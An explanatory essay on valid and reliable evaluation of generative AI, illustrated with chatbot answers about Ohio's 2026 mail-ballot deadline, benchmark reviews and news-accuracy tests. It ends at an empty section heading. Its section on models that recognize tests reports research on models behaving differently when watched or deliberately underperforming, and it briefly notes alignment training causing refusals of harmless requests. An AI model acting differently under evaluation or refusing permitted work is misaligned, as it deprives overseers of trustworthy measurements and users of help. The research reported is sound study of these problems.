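# Valid and reliable evaluation of generative AI, with cases from political use

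## What valid and reliable evaluation means

Generative AI systems produce text, images or other material in response to a request. Developers, regulators, journalists and academics evaluate them by running tests and drawing conclusions from the results, such as that a chatbot gives accurate answers or favours no political party. An evaluation is valid to the extent that the evidence supports the conclusion, and reliable to the extent that the result repeats when the thing measured has not changed. Both ideas come from psychology and education, where people have argued for over a century about what test scores mean. In AI, consistent ways of making evaluations valid and reproducible are only starting to appear, according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a document on which NIST, the US standards agency, invited comments until March 2026.

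Politics is a good place to study the problem. Millions of Americans now use chatbots for election information, as McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Some of their questions have a single answer set by law. On others, such as what a neutral account of abortion would look like, people disagree about what counts as a right answer.

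### One question from a voter

Suppose that in October 2026 a voter asks a chatbot, "I'm voting by mail in Ohio. When does my ballot have to arrive?" According to *S.B. 293 Final Analysis* (Wendel, 2025), from the Ohio legislature's research staff, boards of elections count an ordinary mailed ballot only if it reaches them by 7:30 p.m. on Election Day. That rule took effect on 20 March 2026. Before then, a ballot postmarked by the day before the election could arrive up to four days after the election. Military and overseas voters still have those four days if they sign the envelope before the polls close.

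If the chatbot replied "by Election Day", its answer was true but left out the hour. A complete reply would give the hour, and mention the exception if the voter might be a soldier stationed abroad. A reply based on the four-day rule was correct until March but is now out of date.

A chatbot's answer can also mislead when its sources are good. On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court upheld a Mississippi law under which officials count ballots that were postmarked in time but arrive after Election Day, as Ohio State University's *U.S. Supreme Court Upholds Mississippi Law Permitting Counting of Mail-In Ballots* (2026) records. The ruling lets states accept such ballots, but Ohio has decided not to. A chatbot could therefore cite recent, reputable and true news of the ruling and still lead an Ohio voter to think that a ballot arriving late will count.

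A voter who takes "by Election Day" to mean the postmark date may mail the ballot on Monday and lose the vote. WYSU (2025) reported testimony by Ohio's secretary of state that around 8,000 ballots arrived after Election Day in a November election.

"It works" could mean that an answer is true, complete, current, well sourced or understood, and an answer can meet some of these criteria and not others. A system works as intended when it does what its developer, deployer or researcher set it to do, so they have to say which of these they mean before anyone can test for it.

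It also matters whether a test covers the language model alone or the whole chatbot. A language model is a program that developers train on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The company behind the chatbot usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user writes anything, for instance to send people with election questions to an official website. Many chatbots also use retrieval, which fetches web pages or documents for the model to draw on in its answer. A model whose training ended in 2025 could give the old Ohio rule on its own and the new one with retrieval switched on. A test of the model alone would then be a poor guide to the chatbot, and vice versa.

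### From an idea to a number

*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI researchers face a problem that social scientists have worked on for decades. No instrument measures "democracy" or "ideology" directly, and people dispute what the words mean. The same is true of "reasoning", "stereotyping" and "accurate information". The paper adapts a framework that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001. The framework separates four levels, and the voter's question can be traced through all of them.

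The top level is the background concept, which includes everything people mean by a term. For "accurate information for voters", a county official may care about the exact hour, a campaign lawyer about the exceptions, and a voter about what to do this week. They can all agree at this level that accuracy is good because they have not yet had to choose among these meanings.

The next step is to write the systematized concept, an explicit definition that ties the idea to things one can observe. Wallach and colleagues do this for text that demeans social groups. They first choose which groups to consider, then list linguistic patterns that mark such text, such as comparing a group to animals, and then say how counts of the patterns add up to an overall amount. For the voter's question, an answer might be defined as accurate only if it gives the date and hour in force for the voter's state on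 the day of the question, contains nothing that contradicts the law, and mentions any exception that could apply to the person asking. Writing the definition down lets others dispute each condition. The definition also needs a rule for refusals, outputs in which the model declines to answer, because sending the voter to the county board is safe advice but leaves the question unanswered.

The third level is the instrument, which consists of the prompts, settings, answer key, scoring rules and graders. The choice of graders matters because election lawyers can check an answer against the statute, but only ordinary voters can show whether ordinary voters understand it. Evaluators with thousands of answers to mark often use a model grader, a language model that scores another model's outputs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation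 of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to check such graders against human judgements on a representative sample. It also warns that automation draws evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score. In the Ohio case, a machine can easily check for the string "7:30 p.m.", but that check would pass an answer that gave the right time on the wrong day.

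The last level is the measurements. If 340 of 400 answers meet the definition, the score is 85%. Wallach and colleagues add a process called interrogation, which works back up through the levels. For example, if most of the failed answers omit the military exception, the team may decide that its definition was too strict for a voter who gave no hint of serving in the military, and revise it.

In practice, they argue, AI researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Their examples include StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotyping in language models. Both rely on crowdworkers to apply a high-level definition of a stereotype, and the workers may well disagree about whether a true generalization about a group counts as a stereotype.

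A team makes the same jump with the Ohio question if it hands graders a pile of answers and asks, "Is this accurate, yes or no?" One grader might pass "by Election Day", another might fail it for omitting the hour, and a third, who remembers the old law, might fail it for omitting the four extra days. The team then averages the marks and publishes a percentage, but nobody can say what it measures. Another team's figure for "accuracy" may rest on a different mix of readings, so a reader learns little from comparing the two. When the graders disagree, the team cannot tell whether the definition or the instructions are at fault. An election official can easily discuss and object to a three-part definition, but almost nobody except the engineers can examine the same choices in a scoring script. Wallach and colleagues rightly emphasize this last point, since the official is likely to know things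 about Ohio ballots that the engineers do not.

### Kinds of validity and how each fails

An evaluator who has a definition and an instrument still has to show that the scores mean what they are supposed to mean. True scores are rarely available for comparison, so the evaluator needs several kinds of evidence. Wallach and colleagues describe seven "lenses" for this, and *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) names five main forms, some with subdivisions. The two lists overlap heavily. The table gives the kinds that matter most for political uses, each with an invented example of failure in a test of voter information.

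| Kind of validity | What it means | How a test could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Face | The definition and the test look reasonable to people who examine them | An election official sees at a glance that the answer key gives a date and no hour |
| Content | The test items cover all that belongs to the concept | "Accuracy for voters" rests on 200 questions about deadlines and none about identification |
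| Construct | The score captures the concept it is said to capture | Graders mark down answers without a link, so the "accuracy" score mostly records citation habits |
| Convergent | The score agrees with other sound measures of the same concept | The test puts chatbot A above chatbot B, and county staff who check the same answers against the statute rank them the other way round |
| Discriminant | The score stays apart from measures of different concepts | Long answers score well and short ones badly, whatever facts they contain |
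| Hypothesis | The scores bear out what people already know about the concept | A model without retrieval scores as well on last month's new rules as on old ones, which suggests that the answer key is out of date |
| Predictive | The score predicts the outcome that matters in use | Users of the higher-scoring chatbot post their ballots too late just as often |
| External | The result holds for other people, places, times and conditions of use | The chatbot does well on typed English questions and badly on spoken Spanish ones |
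| Consequential | The effects of using the test are acceptable | The developer raises the score by making the chatbot decline hard questions, and voters with unusual cases get no help |

Wallach and colleagues cite research in which scores on mathematical tasks varied with how often particular numbers appeared in a model's training data. Mathematical skill should not depend on that frequency, so the finding counts against discriminant validity. To illustrate content validity, they describe people with disabilities reviewing a definition of demeaning text and noticing that it omits the familiar pattern of calling disabled people "inspirational". An engineer checking the scoring code could easily miss that omission.

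The two groups classify some of these kinds differently. Wallach and colleagues treat whether the parts of a score combine in the right way as a matter of content validity, while Salaudeen and colleagues treat it as a matter of construct validity. A more important disagreement concerns construct validity itself, which one school in psychology treats as the whole of validity, with every other kind a part of it. Salaudeen and colleagues side with critics of that view. They argue that if success on one kind of mathematics problem reliably predicts success on another, the first test is useful for that prediction even while people dispute whether it measures "reasoning". They group predictive validity with agreement between a test and an established standard, and call both criterion validity. On this view, a political campaign that cares only whether a score forecasts some later behaviour could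 accept a rather unclear concept, but a regulator who wants to know whether a chatbot is neutral would need a clear one.

### Which questions, from whom, counted how

Even with a perfect definition of accuracy, an evaluator must still decide whose questions to use. Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024), in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, extend Adcock and Collier's framework to cover this decision. They describe every measurement task as measuring the *amount* of a *concept* in *instances* from a *population*. Each of the four italicized terms then needs an explicit definition, a procedure and an application, as the concept did above. Evaluators therefore have to examine the context of use and the choice of metric in the same way as the concept.

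Evaluators do the most damage when they leave the population vague. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a search chatbot called ChatSearch. Red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad output, has shown that ChatSearch can produce stereotypes, and the product team wants to know how common they are. If the team estimates this from the red-teaming prompts, it will greatly overestimate what typical users see. Suppose, similarly, that a chatbot errs on 2% of ordinary questions about voting and 30% of trick questions. A test set split evenly between the two gives an error rate of 16%, which describes neither group. Trick questions are still useful to a developer looking for weak spots to repair, and Wallach and colleagues recommend an adversarial population for that purpose.

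Instances also need a definition because, as Chouldechova and colleagues note, a grader may judge an output differently depending on whether the user's input appears beside it. For example, "A ballot postmarked in time may arrive after Election Day" is right for a voter in Mississippi and wrong for one in Ohio, so a grader who sees only the answer cannot mark it. Ballotpedia's *Ohio Gov. Mike DeWine signs bill requiring absentee ballots to be received* counted 14 states that accept late-arriving mail ballots if they are postmarked in time, and Ohio is not among them.

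Finally, the amount could be the share of answers with an error, the share of voters who see at least one error, or the error rate in the worst state. A chatbot with a low national error rate may still do very badly in a state that has just changed its law. The International Network's guide suggests using averages for typical performance and worst-case figures for judging risk. For an election, the worst case seems at least as important as the average, because correct answers given to voters in Oregon don't help a voter in Ohio.

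Drawing a fair sample from the chosen population is harder for chatbots than for most things that social scientists study. Before launch, there are no real conversations to sample. Wallach and colleagues explain that replaying conversations from another chatbot does not solve this, because what people type depends on the system's previous reply. Evaluators increasingly simulate users instead, but must then show that the simulated users behave like real ones. Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not help with deciding what is worth measuring or what to do about the result.

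### Reliability

A measurement can vary for reasons unrelated to the concept it is meant to measure. With chatbots, the main reasons are randomness in the output, the wording of the prompt, the choice of grader and the date of the test.

Language models normally choose each next word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much randomness is involved. Outputs still vary at temperature zero, the least random setting, for instance because of how a provider batches requests from many customers, according to the International Network's guide, which therefore recommends several trials per question. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites a test of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, in which performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed consistently over eight. A voter asks about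 the deadline once and acts on the reply, so an evaluator needs repeated trials to measure how often the chatbot gets it right.

Prompt sensitivity is change in the output caused by wording or format that should not matter. "Mail ballot" and "absentee ballot" mean the same thing to an Ohio voter, so the chatbot should give the same answer for both. Evaluators have to be careful about what they count as a rewording. "Is it fine if my ballot gets there on Thursday?" contains a mistaken assumption that the neutral version lacks. If the chatbot does worse on it, that is a real weakness in a different task, which evaluators would miss if they treated it as noise. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) describe statistical models that can help separate the sources of variation in benchmark results and estimate how difficult each test item is.

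Graders are a source of error. Suppose two graders check the same 100 answers. Each marks 10 as wrong, and 6 of these are the same answers. Each grader therefore marks 4 answers wrong that the other accepts, and both accept the remaining 86. They agree on 6 + 86 = 92 of the 100 answers.

That sounds excellent, but most of it would happen by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for two graders, allows for this:

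κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two graders each picked 10 of the 100 answers at random to mark wrong, they would both say "wrong" with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and both say "right" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Chance agreement is thus 0.82. The graders actually agreed on 92 answers, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.10 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.56, a little over halfway from chance to perfect agreement. If each had marked 50 answers wrong and they had still agreed on 92, chance agreement would have been 0.5 and kappa 0.84. Raw agreement therefore makes graders look more reliable than they are when errors are rare, as they ideally are in tests of voter information.

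Both graders in the example would report an error rate of 10%, so comparing only their totals would show no disagreement. But the rate is 6% if the evaluator counts an answer as wrong only when both graders mark it wrong, and 14% if one grader is enough.

Results from different dates are harder to compare because the correct answer sometimes changes. A chatbot that gave Ohio voters the same deadline in February and in April 2026 was wrong in one of those months. Reliability means consistent results when the thing measured has stayed the same, so before attributing a different result to an unreliable test, an evaluator has to rule out changes in the law, the model, the system prompt and the retrieved pages. The International Network's guide calls for full logs and a record of the model version, the provider and all settings. It adds that a provider may serve a degraded version of what is nominally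 the same model. Without such records, a drop in the score between two dates has too many possible causes to be informative.

High reliability does not make an instrument valid. If both graders use an answer key with the old Ohio rule, they may agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1, and still mark every correct answer wrong. Repeating the test next week would produce the same bad result. Hugging Face reports a similar real case, in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline customer-service tasks under the original scoring. Running that agent many times could produce a steady score that reflects no skill. Agreement statistics and repeated trials detect errors that vary, but not errors common to all graders or runs. Low reliability does limit validity, because a score that varies widely from run to run cannot track a concept closely, however well the concept is defined.

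### Is all this too slow and too expensive?

A company that updates its chatbot every few weeks could object that it will be selling a different product by the time it has defined its concept, consulted election officials, trained graders and checked the scores against voters' behaviour. Evaluation can also be expensive. Hugging Face estimates that running nine models once on nine agent benchmarks costs about $40,000, and that running everything eight times costs roughly $320,000. Questions about ballot deadlines cost much less per answer than long agent tasks, but the human work of building and checking an answer key for fifty states does not shrink in the same way. Wallach and colleagues agree that adopting their framework "will be a lot of work", but argue that fixing the present state of evaluation would be a lot of work by any route.

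Salaudeen and colleagues argue that the evidence needed depends on the claim. They quote the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Suppose that an AI system does well on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Concluding that it can also solve linear algebra exercises from a textbook requires only a modest inference. The same scores give much less support to the claim that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert, because that claim goes much further beyond what was tested.

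Their first step is to decide whether the claim is about something directly measurable, which they call a criterion, or about an abstract construct. If the test measures exactly what the claim is about, the evaluator mainly has to show that the questions cover the subject adequately and that the result holds under the conditions of use. If the claim is about a different measurable thing, the evaluator also needs evidence that the test result predicts it. Claims about an abstract ability require every type of validity evidence, above all evidence of construct validity. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) reduces this to three questions for policymakers: what is the claim, what did the test cover, and do the two match?

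For the Ohio question, broader claims require more evidence and work. "On 20 October this chatbot gave the correct deadline for 47 of 50 states, in reply to this wording" requires an answer key and an afternoon or two. "This chatbot gives voters accurate information about voting" requires repeated tests on registration, identification and much else, in the words voters really use. "Voters can safely rely on this chatbot" requires evidence about what people understood and what they then did. A small newsroom can honestly support the first claim, but the same test does not justify a headline making the third.

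Greater possible harm also calls for stronger evidence. Salaudeen and colleagues ask for stricter evidence and independent replication where a wrong claim could do serious damage, and accept that the same evidence may justify going ahead in one setting but not in another. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) applies similar reasoning to regulators. It rejects any universal accuracy threshold and asks assessors to justify the evidence in light of the claim, the severity of errors, whether people can reverse them, and the feasible alternatives. It also warns against averaging results into a single score that hides a serious weakness. A voter who misses the deadline cannot vote the following week, so a question about the deadline calls for strong evidence even though it looks trivial. Testing also imposes a burden. The European Commission's *New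 paper in Science* (2026) summarizes a proposal by EU staff to weigh that burden against what an evaluation reveals about a risk, and to prefer a lighter test when it is about as informative.

This reply seems right, but it does not make broad claims any easier to support. A company that cannot produce the evidence for "accurate and neutral on elections" has to make a narrower claim, and companies have commercial reasons not to. Rapid product changes are also a weaker excuse than they seem. A new model version makes the old measurements out of date, but the definition of accuracy, the scoring rules and most of the answer key carry over, and the team can rerun the questions in a day. In Ohio, only one line of the answer key went out of date in March 2026.

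## Why benchmark scores do not show where a model will work

Even a valid and reliable test covers only a few of the questions people will ask. Most published scores for language models come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Companies quote these scores when they release a model, and Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) note in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that the scores also appear in procurement guidelines and policy debates. A buyer or an official mostly wants to know whether the model will do a particular job, and that job is rarely in the benchmark.

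Engineers can often infer something about how older technology will perform in untested cases from how it performed in tested ones. For example, a bridge that carries a forty-tonne lorry will also carry a car. Nobody has a comparable rule for language models. Knowing that a chatbot gives the right ballot deadline for Ohio is little help in predicting whether it will give the right one for Indiana.

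Developers design these systems to accept almost any request, so there is no list of intended inputs to test against. Outsiders also know little about how the models are trained. In *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence*, a paper on using language models in political and social research, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) criticize companies for training models on an opaque mix of data and adjusting them to secret standards. A tester who cannot see the training data cannot tell whether a model answered correctly through skill or because the question was in that data. Results also vary with how the prompt is written, and a prompt that works well with one model often works badly with another.

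Argyle and colleagues call success with language models "non-transitive", meaning that success at one task does not carry over to a similar one. For example, a team that shows that a model summarizes parliamentary speeches well has not shown that it can summarize the minutes of a town council. Argyle and colleagues therefore want researchers to validate a language model in every study that uses one, whereas researchers who use a new statistical method can cite its published proof. Companies also withdraw models, which can make it impossible to repeat a study.

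### What one success or one failure shows

Argyle and colleagues conclude that a single success can demonstrate that a model has a capacity, but a single failure cannot support a sweeping claim that the capacity is missing. A model may fail for reasons other than a lack of ability, even if it is still failing at the fiftieth attempt.

This seems right, with two qualifications. First, a success may be due to luck or memory, and a tester has to rule those out. On a five-option question, guessing is right one time in five. Second, the argument concerns what a model *can* do, but someone deciding whether voters should rely on a chatbot wants to know how often it is right in ordinary use. The asymmetry is then reversed, because one wrong deadline disproves the claim that the chatbot always gives the right one, while a single correct answer proves hardly anything.

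Argyle and colleagues list four possible causes of failure. Suppose a county election office asks a model to summarize a ballot measure on abortion in plain Somali. The summary is vague and never explains what a "no" vote would do. Each cause suggests a different check.

The task may be impossible for any language model. If a court has yet to decide whether an old ban would return should the measure fail, neither a model nor the office's own lawyers can state the effect of a "no" vote. The office could therefore start by asking its lawyers whether they can answer the question. Or the task may be too hard for this particular model, perhaps because its training data contained little Somali. In that case, the model's English summary should be clear, and a model trained on more Somali should do better.

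The model may instead have the ability but be hindered by its alignment training, the later stage of training in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful output. This training can lead a model to decline harmless requests or water down its answers. Argyle and colleagues cite studies in which models failed at a task because the prompt contained an irrelevant racial stereotype. If alignment training is the cause here, the same model will probably write a clear Somali summary of a measure on sewer bonds. The last possible cause is the prompt. An office that asked only for "a summary" may get the missing part by asking what each vote would do.

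An office that skips these checks may overinterpret the failure and announce that language models cannot explain ballot measures in Somali, when it has tested only one model with one prompt. Or it may underinterpret the failure and spend months rewording the prompt for a model that was trained on too little Somali. Argyle and colleagues ask researchers to publish their failures with full details of the model, settings and prompt, so that others can avoid both mistakes.

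"Beyond any model" is the hardest of the four verdicts to establish, because later models may succeed where current ones really do fail. In April 2025 the paper listed complex reasoning, deep subject expertise and counting the letter R in "strawberry" among the things that models struggled with. Later that year models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and by the autumn of 2026 AI systems had proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades.

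### A review of 445 benchmarks

Benchmark designers could reduce the uncertainty by saying exactly what their tests cover. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how many do by reviewing articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 articles for "benchmark" together with "LLM" (large language model) or "language model", which left 2,189. A language model screened these down to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read those, kept 445, and recorded how each defined what it measured, which tasks it used, how it scored the answers and what its authors claimed.

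About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions (47.8%) to be contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 12% took all their test items from readily available datasets, and another 27% took some of them that way. Reusing items can subtly distort a score. The AIME, an American mathematics exam, does not allow calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's AIME score is therefore a poor guide to how it handles harder arithmetic. A voter-information test that borrowed its questions from an official page of frequently asked questions would have a similar defect, since such pages deal with common cases.

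Only 16.0% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models. At an ordinary sample size of 400 questions, a score of 85% has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points either way from the sampling of questions alone, so another model that scores 87% may be no better.

Just over half of the articles (53.4%) offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure. This standard was easy to meet, because authors only had to suggest that their design came closer to what users want.

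Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Designers should define the phenomenon, keep other skills out of the score, sample tasks that represent the whole area, and be open about the limits of reused data. They should also guard against contamination (the leaking of test questions into training data), compare models with proper statistics, analyse the errors, and argue explicitly for the benchmark's validity. Bean and colleagues apply this list to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. GSM8K does well on definition and sampling. But models scored markedly lower on new questions of the same kind, which suggests contamination, and its designers published no error analysis. For voter information, such an analysis might show that wrong answers cluster in states that have recently changed their laws, which an average score would not show.

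The review's exact percentages deserve some caution. Two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 papers, and their agreement beyond chance averaged only 0.52 on a scale similar to Cohen's kappa. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release outside conferences, some of which matter a lot in practice.

### Concept, question format and model size

Vague definitions affect benchmark scores. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. Two benchmarks that measure the same concept should rank the models similarly, and benchmarks for different concepts should agree less. They excluded eight benchmarks because the models barely differed on them or answer formatting distorted the results.

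Safety benchmarks often ranked models differently from others meant to measure the same thing, such as bias or refusal. Rankings from reasoning benchmarks matched those from knowledge benchmarks about as closely as those from other reasoning benchmarks. The format of the questions and scoring predicted how similar two rankings would be about twice as strongly as the concept being tested did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

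BBQ is a well-known test of social bias. One item mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't say. A model may choose John because of a stereotype, or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings by BBQ accuracy resembled rankings on reasoning tests more than rankings on other bias tests. Yet companies often report BBQ accuracy as the only bias result for a new model. Desai and colleagues add that weak agreement among safety benchmarks need not mean the tests are bad, since a concept like bias may have several parts that vary separately.

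Scores on different abilities may also rise together because larger models tend to do better at everything. Desai and colleagues did not separate out this effect. In the master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) tries to do so by combining two existing methods.

One is factor analysis, which psychologists use to infer a few hidden abilities from many test scores. It allows for error in each test but takes no account of model size, so the main "ability" it finds may be little more than size under another name. The other method, observational scaling laws, comes from computer science. It condenses the scores into a few numbers and uses them to predict performance elsewhere, but it makes no allowance for error, so the quirks of each test get mixed up with ability. Kearns's "structured capabilities model" has two parts, which in simplified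 form are:

capability = weight × log(model size) + a remainder that size does not explain

score = loading × capability + error specific to the test

Model size is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Taking the logarithm makes each doubling of size count equally. The loading is how much a test draws on a capability, and the statistical model includes several capabilities, each with its own weight and loadings. Before fitting the statistical model, Kearns transforms the scores to account for lucky guesses and for the S-shaped curve that scores tend to follow as model size increases.

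Kearns applied the method to 4,395 openly available models and 19 sets of multiple-choice questions, on tasks such as spotting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. Ordinary factor analysis found one dominant factor, which rose with model size and accounted for 72% of the variation that the tests shared. The new method found three substantial factors, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14%. Transforming the scores appears to explain most of this change, because a version that used the transformed scores but left size out produced almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). Kearns, however, treats the change as a benefit of including model size.

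In a more practical test, Kearns hid one set of questions at a time, fitted the method to the models with the lowest 80% of scores on it, and predicted the scores of the rest. The method's average squared error was 1.156, against 1.473 for observational scaling laws and 3.561 for a prediction from model size alone. It beat size alone on all 19 sets but beat the scaling laws on only 12. Its average advantage over the scaling laws was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from a single set of questions, on sequences of events.

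Scores on some tasks can therefore help predict scores on others, which is a start towards a theory of how cases resemble each other. But all 19 tasks came from the same collection and used multiple choice, so an election office could not use these results to predict how a chatbot will handle a confused question about postmarks.

### Six chatbots and the same day's news

Tests of finished products can show directly how much accuracy changes with the conditions. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with web search on from 9 to 22 February 2026: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o mini. Each day, a language model wrote 25 five-option questions from new articles on each of six regional BBC services, in English, Arabic, French, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. This produced 2,100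 questions and 12,600 answers.

The chatbots answered 88.1% of questions correctly overall, ranging from 69.0% for GPT-4o mini to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. These are good results for events that reporters had covered only hours earlier. The table shows the effect of changing the language, the form of the question or the system's access to the web.

| Change in conditions | Accuracy without the change | Accuracy with the change |
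|---|---|---|
| Hindi in place of the other five languages | 88.9–91.3% | 79.3% |
| Free answers in place of five options (one day in April) | 86.9% | 70.2–71.1% |
| A false detail added to the question (four chatbots, English) | 88–96% | 19–70% |
| Web search switched off (English) | 89–97% | 51–61% |

All six chatbots did worst in Hindi, although they wrote it fluently. The problem was mostly the sources they retrieved. For example, BBC Hindi reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but chatbots answered from English-language sources, which gave 10–12%. Across all languages, 71.5% of the errors came from failing to find relevant material or finding a source with different details. Some of those errors are debatable, because the answer key followed one BBC article and a chatbot could be marked wrong for relying on another respectable source. Suzgun and colleagues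 also point out that they sent every query from servers in the United States, which may have favoured English sources, and that BBC Hindi carries more of the local stories on which chatbots do badly in any language.

Three model graders marked each free-form answer and agreed on about 95% of them. The six chatbots ranked in the same order as under multiple choice, so a newspaper could use either format to find out which is best. But the multiple-choice figure would badly mislead a newspaper that wants to know how often readers will get a wrong answer, because readers do not usually supply five options with their questions.

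The largest drops came from questions with false details. One asked what share of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, the White House had begun or completed "according to the Heritage Foundation". The BBC article had attributed its figure, 53%, to the Center for Progressive Reform. The correct answer was a sixth option, that there was not enough information. GPT-5 got 19% of such questions right, close to the 16.7% expected from guessing, and Grok 4 got 70%. Suzgun and colleagues wrote these questions to be misleading and used only 100 per chatbot, so the results are not error rates for everyday use, though people do misremember who said what, especially in politics.

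Newer models have appeared since February, so the absolute figures will have changed. The gaps between conditions are more useful, but they are hard to extend to combinations of conditions. The study included no question that was in Hindi, contained a false detail and called for a free-form answer. Adding up the three losses to estimate their combined effect would assume that they are independent, and there is no good reason to think so.

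### Models that recognize a test

All of these results also rest on the assumption that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. If it can tell the two apart, it might behave better because someone is checking, behave worse because it treats the situation as unreal, or deliberately do badly. In each case, the score would describe only how the model behaves under test.

Recent models can often tell a test from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked whether each came from a test. Their measure, AUROC, is here the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families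 the newest model scored highest.

Measuring this ability raises validity problems. Li and colleagues found that results depended on how the question was worded, and that questions that worked well with one model could reveal much less of the ability in another. The judging models also tended to classify transcripts written by Claude models as real use, regardless of which company had made the judge. Which model wrote a transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores on real-use transcripts, so writing style explains some of the apparent recognition.

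The experiment shows that models can recognize tests when asked to. It did not measure whether they notice tests unprompted or act differently as a result, but Li and colleagues cite other work in which researchers altered the internal signals associated with this awareness and saw safety-related behaviour change. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, separates detecting a test from changing behaviour because of it. It argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead if they do not specify which was measured.

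*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. These studies concern safety more than politics, but a political questionnaire of forty agree-or-disagree statements looks much more like a test than a voter's question about a ballot does.

### Benchmarks and testing in use

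Benchmarks are still worth keeping because they are cheap, anyone can repeat them, and every model gets the same questions. A researcher could run older ones such as SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, on a laptop within a few hours. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks gave AI researchers shared goals, and Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, credit them with helping to bring about major improvements. A developer who wants to know whether an update broke something that used to work has few better tools. The cost advantage has shrunk, though. In 2022, one run of HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, on 30 models cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models alone.

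Weidinger and colleagues argue that benchmarks are a poor guide to how a product performs in use, and that AI evaluation should learn from how drugs and cars are made safe. Drug companies test a medicine in stages before it goes on sale, and doctors and patients report side effects afterwards. Such reports helped to reveal that Covid-19 vaccines could cause inflammation of the heart, and led to a warning and adjusted dosing for boys aged 12 to 17. Car regulators changed their idea of a safe car as they learned from accidents. They first concentrated on bad drivers, then on protecting the car's occupants, and later, in Europe, on protecting pedestrians and cyclists as well. Evaluators of generative AI had done little of this by the end of 2023, when fewer than 6% of evaluations took account of how people interact with the system.

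Evaluators testing a model for misinformation can check from its output whether a claim is true. They need a study with people to find out whether the claim is believed, and a study of the platforms and groups through which it travels to find out how it spreads. Schwartz and colleagues call the failure to capture how people interpret and act on AI output arguably the biggest weakness of benchmarks. They recommend field testing, which observes systems in regular use.

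Simulated users are cheaper than real ones and more interactive than a list of questions, but every automated stage can introduce error. Caban's *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) offers a rough model in which the losses multiply. If writing the tasks, simulating the users and grading the results preserve 70%, 80% and 75% of the valid signal respectively, only 42% is left. Caban presents the model as a heuristic, and it assumes that the losses are independent. The evidence is firmer for the simulation stage, where a study Caban cites found that AI agents' success rates differed by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user.

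The case for testing in use is persuasive, but the comparison with medicine is weaker for elections. A patient with chest pains goes to a doctor, who can report a suspected side effect. A voter whose ballot arrives too late may never learn that officials rejected it, and may not connect the rejection with a chatbot's answer three weeks earlier. The election is over before anyone has collected enough reports to see a pattern. Election offices therefore have more reason than most to test with people beforehand, as Weidinger and colleagues also recommend for products in general. An office in Ohio could ask 200 residents to use a chatbot to plan the return of an imaginary ballot, then check whether their plans would work. This costs more than a benchmark but puts no real ballots at risk. If many of the volunteers mistook the arrival deadline for a postmark deadline, the office could add questions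 about postmarks to its benchmark and rerun them after every update.

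## Chatbots answering voters' questions in the 2026 US midterms

In roughly the year before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, at least five organizations tested how well chatbots answer voters' questions. Their headline failure rates range from 0% to 90%, but they defined failure differently, asked different questions and tested different products. Much of the difference in rates disappears when the comparison is limited to similar definitions, questions and products.

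### Five tests of one season

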